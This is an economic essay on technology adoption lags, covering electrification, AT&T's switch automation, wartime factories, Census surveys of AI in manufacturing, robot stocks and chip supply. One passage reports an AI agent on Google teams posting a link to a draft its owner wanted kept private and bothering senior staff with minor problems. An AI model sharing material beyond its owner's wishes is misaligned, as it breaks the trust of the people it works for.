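Adoption times for the three steel processes varied widely with the type of machine. Electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap with an electric current, took 48 years to reach the average country, while oxygen steelmaking, which blows pure oxygen into molten iron, took 14. Solar power is newer than both and took longer than either. So a forecaster can infer very little about how long AI will take to reach industry from its recency alone.

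The best available figures for individual countries are in the Comin and Hobijn draft, with the reservations already given. The adoption lag for electricity was 14 years in Britain, 20 in the United States, 25 in Japan and 32 in the other rich countries. For oxygen steelmaking, it was 8 years in the United States, 9 in Britain and Japan, and 14 in the others. None of the three studies covers industrial robots, the technology most similar to the machines that an industrial explosion would need.

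WIPO's report also includes dates that the International Energy Agency compiled for energy and industrial technologies. The dates cover each technology's prototype, its first sale, and when it first reached 1% of the market in any country.

| Technology and first country | Prototype to market | Market to 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| LED lights, Britain | 10 | 10 |
| Nuclear power, France | 18 | 6 |
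| Wind power, Denmark | 21 | 10 |
| Electric-car batteries, Norway | 29 | 6 |
| Solar power, Germany | 29 | 25 |
| Direct reduced iron, United States | 62 | 8 |

*Years, as reported by WIPO.*

In all six cases, turning the prototype into a product took at least as long as the first country then took to reach a 1% share, and usually much longer. Direct reduced iron, which is made from ore without melting it, took 62 years to reach the market. Slow product development helps to explain an odd result in Fink and colleagues' data. They date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, and the lags in 21 countries are all between 33 and 40 years. Countries that differ so much in wealth and policy would not normally have such similar lags. They all began adopting at about the same time, once there was an electric car worth buying, so most of the apparent adoption lag was slow product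 development.

### Which number a forecaster can borrow

The averages of 41 to 45 years are a poor basis for forecasting AI adoption because they mix slow product development with slow adoption, and poor countries with rich ones. By the measure these studies use, generative AI has already arrived almost everywhere, since WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in 2022. That speed depended on phones, computers and networks that people already had, and first use does not show how much people use a technology. Comin and Mestieri found that once a technology has arrived, countries outside the rich group use it about half as intensively as rich ones do.

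For AI that runs physical machinery in a leading economy, a range of 8 to 20 years from invention to first real use is defensible. This range spans the American figures for oxygen steelmaking and electricity, and the rich-country trend falls near its lower end. However, it rests on very few cases, and the upper figure comes from a country where the model's date is known to be wrong. The lag should also be counted from when someone has a working machine, which for a general-purpose factory robot may not have happened yet. Counting from the release of ChatGPT would make the forecast several years too early.

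If engineers produced such a robot in 2030, this range would put its first real use in the leading countries between 2038 and 2050, and wide use would come later. American cotton growers, who only had to change their seed, then needed another ten years to plant the new seed on 80% of their land. Manufacturers who have to buy equipment would probably need longer. AI could shorten any of these steps, but we can't tell by how much from past lags, because people did the engineering and installation in every case.

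Technologies seem to take longer to be adopted when their users have to build more first. Oxygen furnaces could go into steelworks that already had ore, railways and customers. Electricity needed power stations and wires before most factories could use it.

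## Why factories changed slowly for electricity and quickly in wartime

American factories first used electric motors in 1883, the year after Edison began selling power in New York, but their productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s. A shortage of power stations explains only part of the delay. Owners also had to learn what motors were good for, and then decide when it was worth rebuilding a factory around them.

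### From one shaft to many motors

A typical nineteenth-century factory had a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineering journals of the period to identify the drawbacks of this arrangement. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and by estimates from the time they used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, work stopped across a whole room. Owners also had to place their machines in rows beneath the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

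The first electric motors replaced only the steam engine. Owners kept the shafts and belts, and in some textile mills one motor drove more than a thousand looms. This suited small workshops, whose little steam engines wasted coal, and mills that wanted power from a distant waterfall. In the 1890s engineers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which was called *group drive*. A firm could then run one department at night without turning the shafts in the others, and typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost.

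The large gains came with *unit drive*, which put a motor on every machine. It usually cost more to install than group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, and a plant could need five to seven times as much motor capacity. But with no shafts overhead, a firm could arrange its machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the building and add machines without stopping the others. The superintendent of one locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power.

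In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor at Columbia University, summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they probably exaggerate the typical gain. Even a tenth of the reported gain would have been worth more than the coal.

Nobody counted how many factories used each system, so Devine infers from textbooks, machine-tool designs and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War. A General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

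### The surge of the 1920s

The figures for factory power come from an earlier memorandum by Devine, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982).

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Steam engines driving machines directly (million horsepower) | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 4.6 | 127 | 78 |
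| 1899 | 5% | 8.0 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 12.0 | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 11.5 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 6.9 | 322 | 75 |

*US manufacturing. The last two columns are indexes, with 1879 as 100.*

Electric motors supplied more than half of factory power by 1919, yet output per hour grew by only 1.1% a year in the decade before then, compared with 5.6% a year in the decade after. Output rose 64% in the 1920s, while factories used 5% fewer hours of labour and only 8% more capital. The timing fits Devine's account, in which most early motors turned shafts in factories that owners had laid out for steam. Owners also kept buying steam engines to drive machines directly, and the total power of these engines grew by half between 1899 and 1909. Electricity's share of factory power probably overstates electrification in the 1920s, because unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, needed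 much more motor capacity to run the same machines.

In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), David and Wright report that manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital together, grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of industry, which suggests a common cause. Capital also became more productive in the industries that electrified more. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), Paul David estimated that the growth of electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration. That is only a correlation, and firms with good prospects may have built new plants and bought motors at the same time.

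David and Wright think the electrification of factories depended partly on changes in the labour market. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year were arriving in the United States. War and then new laws ended mass immigration, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep their workers. Ford also explained its assembly-line methods openly to other manufacturers, so the ideas spread quickly.

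### Why owners waited

David and Wright's main explanation for the slow start is that old plants were still profitable. An owner who has already paid for a plant compares its running costs with the full cost of a new one, including the building. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old plant spends $60 per unit on labour and $30 on everything else. A new one would spend $42 on labour and $28 on other running costs, plus $25 for the plant itself. The new plant is cheaper to run, but its full cost is $95 per unit instead of $90, so the owner keeps the old one. If wages rise by 50%, the old plant's cost rises to $120 and the new one's to $116, so rebuilding becomes worthwhile.

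Expert advice from AI could make a new plant cheaper to design, but it would otherwise barely change this calculation, because the owners were not making a mistake. Cheap robot labour might even keep old plants open longer. With labour at a tenth of its original cost, the old plant in the example makes a unit for $36 and the new one for $57. Owners would put robots into their existing buildings, as earlier owners attached motors to existing shafts. Keeping old plants open matters less for an industrial explosion, which depends mainly on additional plants.

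Falling prices were another reason to wait. After 1914, electricity rates fell substantially in real terms as utilities built larger power stations and wider networks. In general, buying equipment now rather than a year later makes sense only if the year's gain from it exceeds a year's interest on its price plus the fall in its price over that year. For a $100,000 robot that gets 20% cheaper each year, with interest at 5%, the gain has to exceed $25,000. Rapid progress in robotics raises that threshold, so AI could strengthen this reason to wait. But a large enough gain would still justify buying now. The robot in Forethought's example does $240,000 worth of work a year, which would be almost ten times the threshold.

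Manufacturers also lacked equipment and skills. In 1901 toolmakers generally did not build machines that a motor could drive directly, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. Someone also had to work out the new layout before output would improve. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation free of charge. AI could do much of what those engineers did at very little cost, and cheap advice would reduce this cause of delay more than any other. Robots could take over some of the installation work, but the toolmakers would still need time to redesign their machines.

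Countries that adopted electricity later could copy what Americans had learned. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan's factories were more fully electrified than America's by 1930, partly because many small workshops went straight from hand work to electric motors. This suggests that a lack of know-how had slowed the pioneers. It also suggests that advice has limits, because the first firms to run a plant with robots would have nobody to copy. They could simulate layouts with AI but would still have to find out which ones worked.

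The remaining cause is knowledge that staff build up in a particular plant. Atkeson and Kehoe (2006), in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, tried to measure its effect. In their model, each plant is built with the best design available at the time, then becomes more productive for 20 years or more as its staff learn. An owner closes it when a new plant, with a better design but no experience, would be worth more. When designs start improving faster, the plants with the least experience close first.

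Atkeson and Kehoe set the pace of learning in their model from 1988 census data on how American plants grow and shrink with age, and did not fit the model to the history of electricity. In the model, new designs took 46 years to account for half of output. Electric motors took about 50 years to reach half of factory power, counting from 1869 as Atkeson and Kehoe do. That is 14 years before the first factory motor, but the time taken to climb from 5% to 50% does not depend on the starting date. That climb took 19 years in the model and about 20 in reality. Without learning, new designs in the model needed only four years to reach half of output.

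Four years is a rough guide to what AI could achieve if it gave every new plant the know-how of an experienced one from its first day. Robots that shared what they learned would make that easier. But the model leaves out construction time and lets workers and equipment move freely between plants, so the real figure would be higher. The contrast also depends on how one measures learning. Atkeson and Kehoe infer it from the growth of plants, which can also grow because they win customers. With a rival estimate based on plants' productivity, the model gives only six years, which would leave little delay for AI to remove.

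### Replacing the telephone operators

AT&T took most of a century to automate the job of telephone operator, although it had few of the usual reasons for delay. Operators connected calls by hand and made up more than half of the company's workforce. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, point out that AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and was already testing automatic switches in the 1900s. Mechanical switching dates from 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island, California, in June 1978.

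Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the first thirty years of the delay largely to how the operators' work was tied to the rest of the business. AT&T had built its prices, billing, accounting, equipment and customer service around the operators. A switch that only connected calls would have disrupted all of these, so the company had to adapt the machine and the business to each other. Expert AI could have planned many of these changes sooner. Robots able to do everything an operator did might have made most of them unnecessary.

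Over the next sixty years, the pace of adoption depended more on the size of local markets. A hundred subscribers can form 4,950 pairs, but ten thousand can form about 50 million, so manual switching was far harder in large cities than in small towns. Automatic switches paid for themselves in the cities first. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross report that AT&T automated over half of its network between 1920 and 1940. Smaller exchanges had to wait until the technology improved or the towns grew. Cheap robot labour could reduce the cost of installing a switch, though it would also reduce the cost of staffing the old switchboard.

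AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and a competitor might have forced it to move sooner. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that regulation explains the delay, because AT&T could justify higher charges by investing in new equipment. Their argument addresses the incentive to invest better than the lack of rivals, so the ninety years AT&T took are probably near the slow end of what to expect.

### The wartime conversion

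Industry changed much faster when the government wanted weapons. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. Total manufacturing output only roughly doubled over the same period, so much of the increase in aircraft came from moving people, materials and factories out of other work.

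The most famous of the new plants was Willow Run, which Ford built near Detroit to make B-24 bombers. Ford broke ground in the spring of 1941, and the first complete bomber left the line in the autumn of 1942. By the end of that year the plant had made only 56. Ford had promised a bomber an hour, and came close to that rate in 1944, about three years after construction began.

Simpler products took less time. Chrysler agreed to build a tank factory in August 1940 and completed its first tank in April 1941, before the building was finished. The first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took about eight months to build, but by 1944 the average was about six weeks.

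The government removed most of the reasons for waiting. It paid for about two-thirds of the new wartime plant and equipment, often owning the factories and leasing them to companies, and it guaranteed to buy what they made. Companies didn't have to consider whether a new plant would earn more than an old one, or whether machines would be cheaper next year. In February 1942 the government stopped the production of civilian cars, which freed the car makers' factories, managers and engineers for war work. There were also plenty of workers at first, because about 15% of the labour force was unemployed in 1940. That fell to only about 1% by 1944. Millions of women took industrial jobs, and managers divided skilled work into small steps that people could learn quickly.

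The companies also used methods they already understood. The aircraft maker Consolidated had designed and flown the B-24 before Ford became involved, and Ford sent engineers to study Consolidated's factory in San Diego. Car makers had been running moving assembly lines for more than 25 years. The Liberty ship used an outdated type of steam engine, partly because firms could make it without the turbines and gears that the navy needed. By 1939, 86% of factory power was electric, so the war effort began with the kind of factory that had taken half a century to develop.

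Most of the growth came from using more labour and capital. By Devine's figures, manufacturing output rose 78% between 1937 and 1948, while hours worked rose 50% and capital rose 41%. Output per hour grew by only 1.6% a year, compared with 5.6% in the 1920s. The comparison is rough, because the 1937–1948 period includes a recession and the return to civilian production. But it suggests that the war is much better evidence of how fast a country can expand production with familiar methods than of how fast it can learn new ones.

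Even with a proven design and public money, Willow Run took about three years to reach its planned rate. Ford had to make thousands of special tools, the Army kept changing the bomber's design, and many workers left because there was little housing nearby. Robots would not have needed housing, and AI could probably have designed the tools faster, but neither would have prevented the Army's design changes.

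Building the first factory run entirely by robots would be more like electrification, because nobody would yet know the best way to do it. Once one worked well, a government that feared a rival could pay companies to copy it, and that stage would be more like the wartime expansion. Copying would still depend on the supply of equipment. American production of machine tools rose about sixfold between 1939 and 1942, but the tools remained scarce, and chips or power equipment might also be scarce in an AI build-out.

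### How far the electrification story generalises

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this history in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, but some economists who study it are more cautious. Atkeson and Kehoe conclude that a transition is slow only if firms have accumulated a lot of knowledge about the old technology. In their model, information technology would spread as slowly as electricity only if more than half of the workforce were in organisations with business practices over sixty years old. Steelworks and chemical plants might have that much old know-how to protect, but a new industry making general-purpose robots would not.

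The history itself is also somewhat uncertain. Much of Devine's evidence on what motors did inside factories comes from engineers of the time, some of whom sold motors, while the productivity figures cover whole industries. Few records follow individual plants. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses new data from North Carolina for 1905 to 1926 to help fill this gap. David and Wright warn against taking electrification out of its historical context, since the productivity surge depended on expensive labour and high investment as well as on motors.

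In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that economists have paid too much attention to the cost of adapting to such technologies and too little to their benefits, which vary by technology. They re-examine data on 86,879 American workplaces in 2000. Complex internet systems were more common in big cities, where expertise was easier to find. But workplaces in small towns were somewhat more likely to use email and web browsing, because cheap communication was worth more to them. A technology with large immediate benefits can therefore spread quickly even where adapting to it is hard.

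The difference in immediate savings is a strong reason to doubt that robots would follow the same timetable as motors. Replacing a steam engine with a motor typically saved less than 1% of production costs, and the rest of the gain came only after the owner had rebuilt the plant. A robot that replaced a worker would save much more from the start. Feigenbaum and Gross also note that some inventions that needed little reorganisation, such as hybrid corn, vaccines and antibiotics, spread fast.

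But AT&T's switches also replaced workers, and they took decades to spread. The switch could connect a call, but the company had to find other ways to do the rest of the operator's job. How closely robots follow that precedent depends on how much of each job they can do. Factories could use them without a new layout if they could take over whole jobs, including the parts nobody has written down, but if they could do only nine-tenths of a machinist's job, each plant would have to reorganise around the remaining tenth.

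## How fast manufacturers are adopting AI and robots

AT&T's switches could connect calls decades before the company had finished reorganising around them. American factories that took up AI before 2022 had a similar experience, and economists have unusually good data on it. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to ask manufacturers about AI in two large surveys, and linked the answers to production records. One survey covered about 28,500 plants in 2021, and the other about 55,000 firms in 2017. They compared those firms' results in 2017 with 2012, when they assume almost nobody used AI, and then followed the firms to 2021.

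About 23% of plants used AI in 2021. This counts any use in six activities, such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and any use of particular technologies, such as machine vision. The share was 13% counting only the technologies. Most plants that used AI used it lightly, and it covered only about 8% of production on average. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover generative AI.

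When managers explained what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, 43% named cost, 28% couldn't find a use for it, and 12% lacked the expertise. Only 1% named uncertainty about regulation or standards. Regulation slows down hospitals and self-driving cars, but it seems to have mattered little for the AI that factories were considering.

### Losses first

Plants that used more AI appeared more productive, but slightly less productive once McElheran and colleagues controlled for size, industry, equipment and management. After these adjustments, plants one standard deviation higher on the study's index of AI use produced about 1.3% less from the same inputs.

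Even that comparison could hide a larger loss, because well-run plants may adopt AI sooner. McElheran and colleagues therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects how much AI a plant uses but should not affect its productivity in any other way. They chose whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants without that shortage used more AI, and by this method one standard deviation more AI cut productivity by 44%. (An April 2025 draft by McElheran and colleagues gives a loss of around 60 percentage points, which is probably the same estimate before they converted it from logarithms.)

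The 44% estimate is uncertain because it is scaled up from a small difference in AI use. Plants without the shortage used only about a twelfth of a standard deviation more AI, and produced about 6% less per worker. The method attributes the whole gap to the extra AI, then multiplies it by about twelve to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation. If managers who report a shortage of AI skills run slightly better plants for some other reason, perhaps because they follow new technology more closely, the method would multiply that difference by twelve as well.

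McElheran and colleagues checked for this by looking at workshops that make one-off orders and at firms with a single plant. In both groups, expertise did not lead to more AI use, and they found no clear productivity gap either, as one would expect if expertise matters only through AI. This is reassuring, but the 44% still describes only the plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on expertise, about 3% of the sample. Plants that would have adopted AI anyway may have done much better.

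Comparing firms with their own past gives a far smaller productivity loss. Between 2012 and 2017, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with a fall in productivity of about 2%. This method probably understates the loss because it is more sensitive to errors in measuring AI use.

AI reduced productivity most at older businesses. By the study's estimates for 2012 to 2017, it raised productivity at firms younger than about 13 years and lowered it at older ones. In the 2021 survey, the instrumental-variable estimates show a productivity loss of around two-thirds at plants at least 25 years old and no clear loss at younger ones. Roughly half of the loss at old plants came from abandoning management routines that had worked. Fewer of their shop-floor staff took part in reviewing performance figures, and fewer workers knew the production targets. Firms trying to enter new markets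 lost less.

This matches Atkeson and Kehoe's model of electrification, in which manufacturers are reluctant to switch because they would lose the benefit of what their staff know about the old way of working. The average plant in the 2021 sample was 29 years old. New factories would have no old routines to lose, so this is a bigger obstacle to converting existing industry than to an expansion that relies on new plants.

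### The productivity J-curve

Economists call this pattern the *productivity J-curve* because measured productivity falls or stagnates after firms adopt a technology, then rises above its starting level once they have reorganised.

Part of the dip can come from how statisticians measure output. Suppose a plant makes $100 of goods a week and assigns a tenth of its staff to redesigning the work. Output drops to $90 and measured productivity falls by 10%, although the plant has also produced $10 worth of know-how that nobody records. When the know-how later raises output, the gain appears to have required no investment.

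McElheran and colleagues argue that the factories they studied suffered real disruption as well. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. In the study's example of how disruption could happen, an AI that controls a production line may have to try new settings to find better ones, and the line makes less while it does so. A firm that doesn't yet trust the AI might also keep a backup line running.

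The evidence for the upward part of the J is weaker. Firms that used one standard deviation more AI in 2017 increased their employment by 0.8% more than others over the next four years, and their sales by 0.5% more. But the same difference in AI use was associated with a 2.6% fall in sales, for given inputs, between 2012 and 2017. The two sales figures aren't strictly comparable, but at 0.5% every four years, making up the loss would take about two decades. The later figures also cover only firms that survived. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say when the gains exceed the losses.

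The J-curve can also be used to excuse any disappointing technology, since one can always say the technology is still in its dip. For most plants, the predicted recovery has yet to appear in the data. If each new generation of AI required another reorganisation, the dip would recur each time, slowing growth instead of only delaying it.

### Offices before production lines

The Census Bureau now asks a sample of American businesses about AI every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share using AI rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The share was 25.0% by 1 November, but by then an executive order had led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Among firms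 with at least 250 employees, about 41% used AI.

AI use varies widely by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector (which includes software and publishing) used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and about 14% in retail. It gives no figure for manufacturing, but the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* places manufacturing in the lower half of industries nationally and reports that agriculture, transport and construction also lag.

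*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, provides data for working out the manufacturing figures. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses only whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It then began asking whether they used AI in any business function. The note reports how much the answers changed in each industry and also uses a separate survey of workers.

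| Industry | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | Firms using AI in any function | Workers using generative AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 5% | 12% | 40% |
| Finance | 17% | 30% | 63% |
| Professional services | 23% | 33% | 62% |

*United States, autumn and winter 2025. Several figures follow by arithmetic from the changes that Allen reports.*

The new wording made the most difference in manufacturing, where the share of firms using AI rose to two and a half times its previous level once the Bureau asked about all functions. Some respondents may have read the old question too narrowly, but the obvious explanation is that most manufacturers with AI use it for office work. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI is using it to produce its service, but a furniture maker can write advertisements with AI without changing how it makes furniture.

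*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. The North Carolina analysis finds less use in production, distribution and supply chains.

The share of manufacturing workers using generative AI rose from about 25% to 40% in a year, faster than in finance or professional services. But manufacturers also employ accountants, engineers and sales staff, so this figure could rise a lot without any change on the shop floor.

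It is harder to say how many factories use AI in production. The 2021 plant survey found AI in 23% of plants, while the Census Bureau's narrow question in 2025 found it in 5% of manufacturing firms. Adoption almost certainly did not fall. The plant survey gave managers a list of uses and technologies, which would remind them of AI inside software they had bought, and it counted plants, many of which belong to large firms. The Census Bureau asked a general question about the previous two weeks. Either figure could misstate the level of adoption, and the Bureau's series is more useful for comparing industries.

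Spending data give a much higher figure. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers are not a random sample of businesses. Spending data also don't show where in a business people use AI.

### Robots

An industrial explosion would need robots as well as software, but the number of robots is growing steadily rather than explosively. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use worldwide at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier (*World Robotics 2025*). Davidson and Hadshar report that the most recent doubling of the stock took six years. At 9% a year, the next doubling would take about eight.

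The number of robots in use is growing more slowly because factories are not buying more each year. They installed about 542,000 in 2024 and between 520,000 and 560,000 in each of the three years before. The International Federation of Robotics assumes that a robot lasts 12 years, so at this rate the stock would level off at about 6.5 million, well short of doubling again. China installed more than half of the 2024 total, and the United States about 34,000. These figures end before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026 could have had much effect.

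Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but from a very low base. The market research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025, and IDC estimated about 18,000. Both figures are several times as many as the year before. Many of the robots went to laboratories, schools and exhibitions. The higher estimate is about 3% of the number of conventional robots that factories install in a year. If shipments doubled every year from that level, they would match that number in 2030.

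For now, the typical factory has few robots of any kind. Plants in the 2021 survey averaged 1.7 robots and about 170 workers each.

### Is generative AI spreading unusually fast?

Binder cites the rapid spread of generative AI as a reason to expect short lags. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compares AI's spread with that of earlier technologies in more detail. In 2025, 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, up from about 20% two years earlier. The internet took around five years to reach a level of use that AI reached in two, and personal computers took twenty years after their first buyers to reach most American homes.

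Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these comparisons leave out intensity of use, which was no more than 3.5% of work hours in the August 2024 survey they cite. Like Appel and colleagues, they also attribute part of the speed to the computers and networks that people already had. Early buyers of personal computers had to pay for the machine and had little software to run on it.

More recent figures support both sides. Allen reports that the share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 31% in November 2024 to 41% a year later, while the share who had used it every day of the previous week rose from 9% to 12%. The number of users grew quickly, but the proportion of them who used it daily stayed at about 29%. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), senior executives in four countries reported using AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no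 effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

These surveys predate much of the progress in coding agents. Daily use is also a poor measure of how much people rely on coding agents, since someone who starts ten agents on Monday and checks them on Friday counts as a light user.

The Census Bureau's figures allow a rough estimate of how fast AI is spreading among firms. The share using it rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months. If adoption follows a logistic curve and eventually reaches every firm, that rise implies about nine years to go from 10% to 90%. If only half of all firms ever adopt AI, it implies a little over six years to reach most of that half. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models how two adoption paths, taking 14.6 and 4.4 years, affect workers, and the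 current pace is between them. In the model, the faster path more than triples the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force, because too many need retraining at the same time.

Nine years would be quick for a technology that changes how firms work, but the estimate covers any use of AI in a business, even for a single marketing task. Most factories don't yet have the equipment AI would need to do physical work, so the speed of adoption in offices is weak evidence of how fast factories will adopt it.

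### Could AI shorten its own lag?

The best reason to doubt that history is a guide to the speed of AI adoption is that a sufficiently capable AI could help people install it, which past technologies could not do. Binder's comparison of AGI with skilled workers relies on this, and Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with a similar idea. Educated workers sped up the spread of past technologies by working out how to use them in new settings, and AI might now do that job itself.

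An AI consultant could supply the expertise that 12% of managers in the 2021 survey lacked and find uses for the 28% who saw none. For the 43% who complained about cost, it could make advice and software cheaper, but not machinery.

In the study's main result, the plants that suffered the 44% loss were those that adopted AI because they had the expertise. If AI made expertise easy for every plant to get, more plants might adopt it and go through the same dip. To shorten the lag, AI would also have to help with the reorganisation, for instance by getting plants to keep the routines that older ones dropped. This would be harder than advising on software, though the evidence doesn't rule it out.

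Reports from late 2026 say AI makes individuals much faster but companies hardly any faster. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, writes that executives everywhere, including at a giant manufacturer in the Midwest, tell him about teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive. These teams quickly finish work that used to take dozens of people months, but they cause political infighting instead of a boom. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, an Axios article, quotes a consultant who says that individuals report gains but companies see almost none. She also cites the economist Torsten Slok's finding that revenue per worker has been flat at large American companies outside the biggest technology firms.

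These reports are weaker evidence of resistance than they seem. If a manufacturer with 50,000 staff had five such teams of three, and each team did ten times as much work, the company's output would rise by about 0.3%. At a hundred times as much work, it would rise by about 3%. Gains from a few such teams would be hard to see in the accounts even if nobody resisted them. The multiples come from executives' impressions and probably describe particular projects rather than a year's work. Revenue per worker also misses any gains that competition passes on to customers as lower prices.

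Mollick gives a reason why the number of these teams may not grow quickly. He calls today's AI a "single-player" technology, built for one person working with one AI or directing several agents. When Google researchers put an AI agent on more than 20 real teams for five months, it got a lot done. But it also posted a link to an unfinished draft that its owner wanted to keep private, and it bothered senior people with minor problems. A skilled recruit would learn within weeks whom to ask and what not to share, so the comparison between AI and new workers doesn't yet hold on this point.

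It may hold later, because understanding who decides what in an organisation is a skill, and companies have a strong incentive to train models in it. Other obstacles have less to do with skill. A consultant told Peck that firms worried about liability were stopping AI projects, and Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms will have to reorganise their data before AI can use it well. A company that already keeps good records could skip that work, as could a new one that starts with AI. Since the younger firms in the manufacturing study also lost least, AI may shorten the lag mostly by helping new companies displace old ones. That could happen quickly in an office business, but a new manufacturer has to build a plant first.

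### Signs of faster adoption in factories

Most widely reported figures, such as AI subscriptions, chatbot users and the share of firms using AI for anything, could rise to 100% without any change in factories. A few narrower measures would be better evidence of adoption in manufacturing.

The simplest measure is the share of manufacturers that use AI in production. The Census Bureau's regular survey stopped tracking this separately in November 2025, but its supplement covers 15 business functions. If the Bureau repeated the supplement and published the production figure for manufacturers, the results would show whether AI use was spreading from office work to production.

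Repeating the 2021 plant survey would be even more informative. If AI were shortening its own lag, plants that adopted it in 2026 should show a smaller dip than those that adopted it before 2021, and the improvement should be greatest at plants over 25 years old, which have the most to reorganise. If the dip were smaller only at young plants, that would suggest AI was helping new factories without making old ones easier to convert.

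Robot installations would show whether software gains were reaching physical work. To double the world's stock of robots in three years, factories would have to install more than three times as many a year as they did in 2024. Doubling it in one year, the pace that Davidson and Hadshar think robot factories could reach, would take about nine times as many as in 2024. Several years of growth above 20% would be an early sign that the gains were reaching physical work, especially if the growth came from industries that have few robots now, such as food and furniture, rather than from car and electronics makers replacing old machines.

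The most direct measure is how long a company takes to get an AI-run production line working at its second and tenth plants compared with its first. If the first line took two years and the tenth took a few weeks, most of the lag would occur only once. If the tenth still took a year, the lag would recur at every plant despite better AI models. Few companies publish these figures, although industrial robot makers and installers must have plenty.

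## Whether AI progress waits for chips, factories and power

AI companies can adopt their own models without installing new machinery, but the chips that run those models come from some of the world's most complicated factories and need data centres and electricity. If AI research needs a steady supply of new chips, AI companies depend on physical industry too.

### Three loops and what each must build

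*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops. The software loop runs on chips that a company already owns. The other two depend on industry, because AI either designs better chips for existing plants to make or helps build more chip plants.

| Step | Time it has taken |
|---|---|
| Train a new model on existing chips | Weeks to months |
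| Take a new chip from first design to volume production | Two to three years |
| Fill an existing building with 100,000 chips | Four months at the fastest |
| Build a large data centre | One to three years |
| Build an advanced chip plant | Two to four years |
| Connect a new power station to the US grid | About five years |

*Typical or recent times, mostly from before AI could do much of the work.*

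Existing factories can make chips with better designs, but a wafer of advanced chips takes about three months to go through hundreds of steps, and researchers benefit only as the new chips arrive. Some advances also depend on new equipment around the chip. A comment on the 2026 forum post *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that the next big increase in model size will need Nvidia's Kyber rack, which holds 147 terabytes of fast memory, and that companies will finish installing these racks only in 2028–2029.

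New chip production takes the longest to start. Chip plants that opened between 1990 and 2020 took just under two years on average to go from the start of construction to production, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, needed about three and a half years for its first plant in Arizona. The most advanced chips also require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. It shipped 44 of them in 2024.

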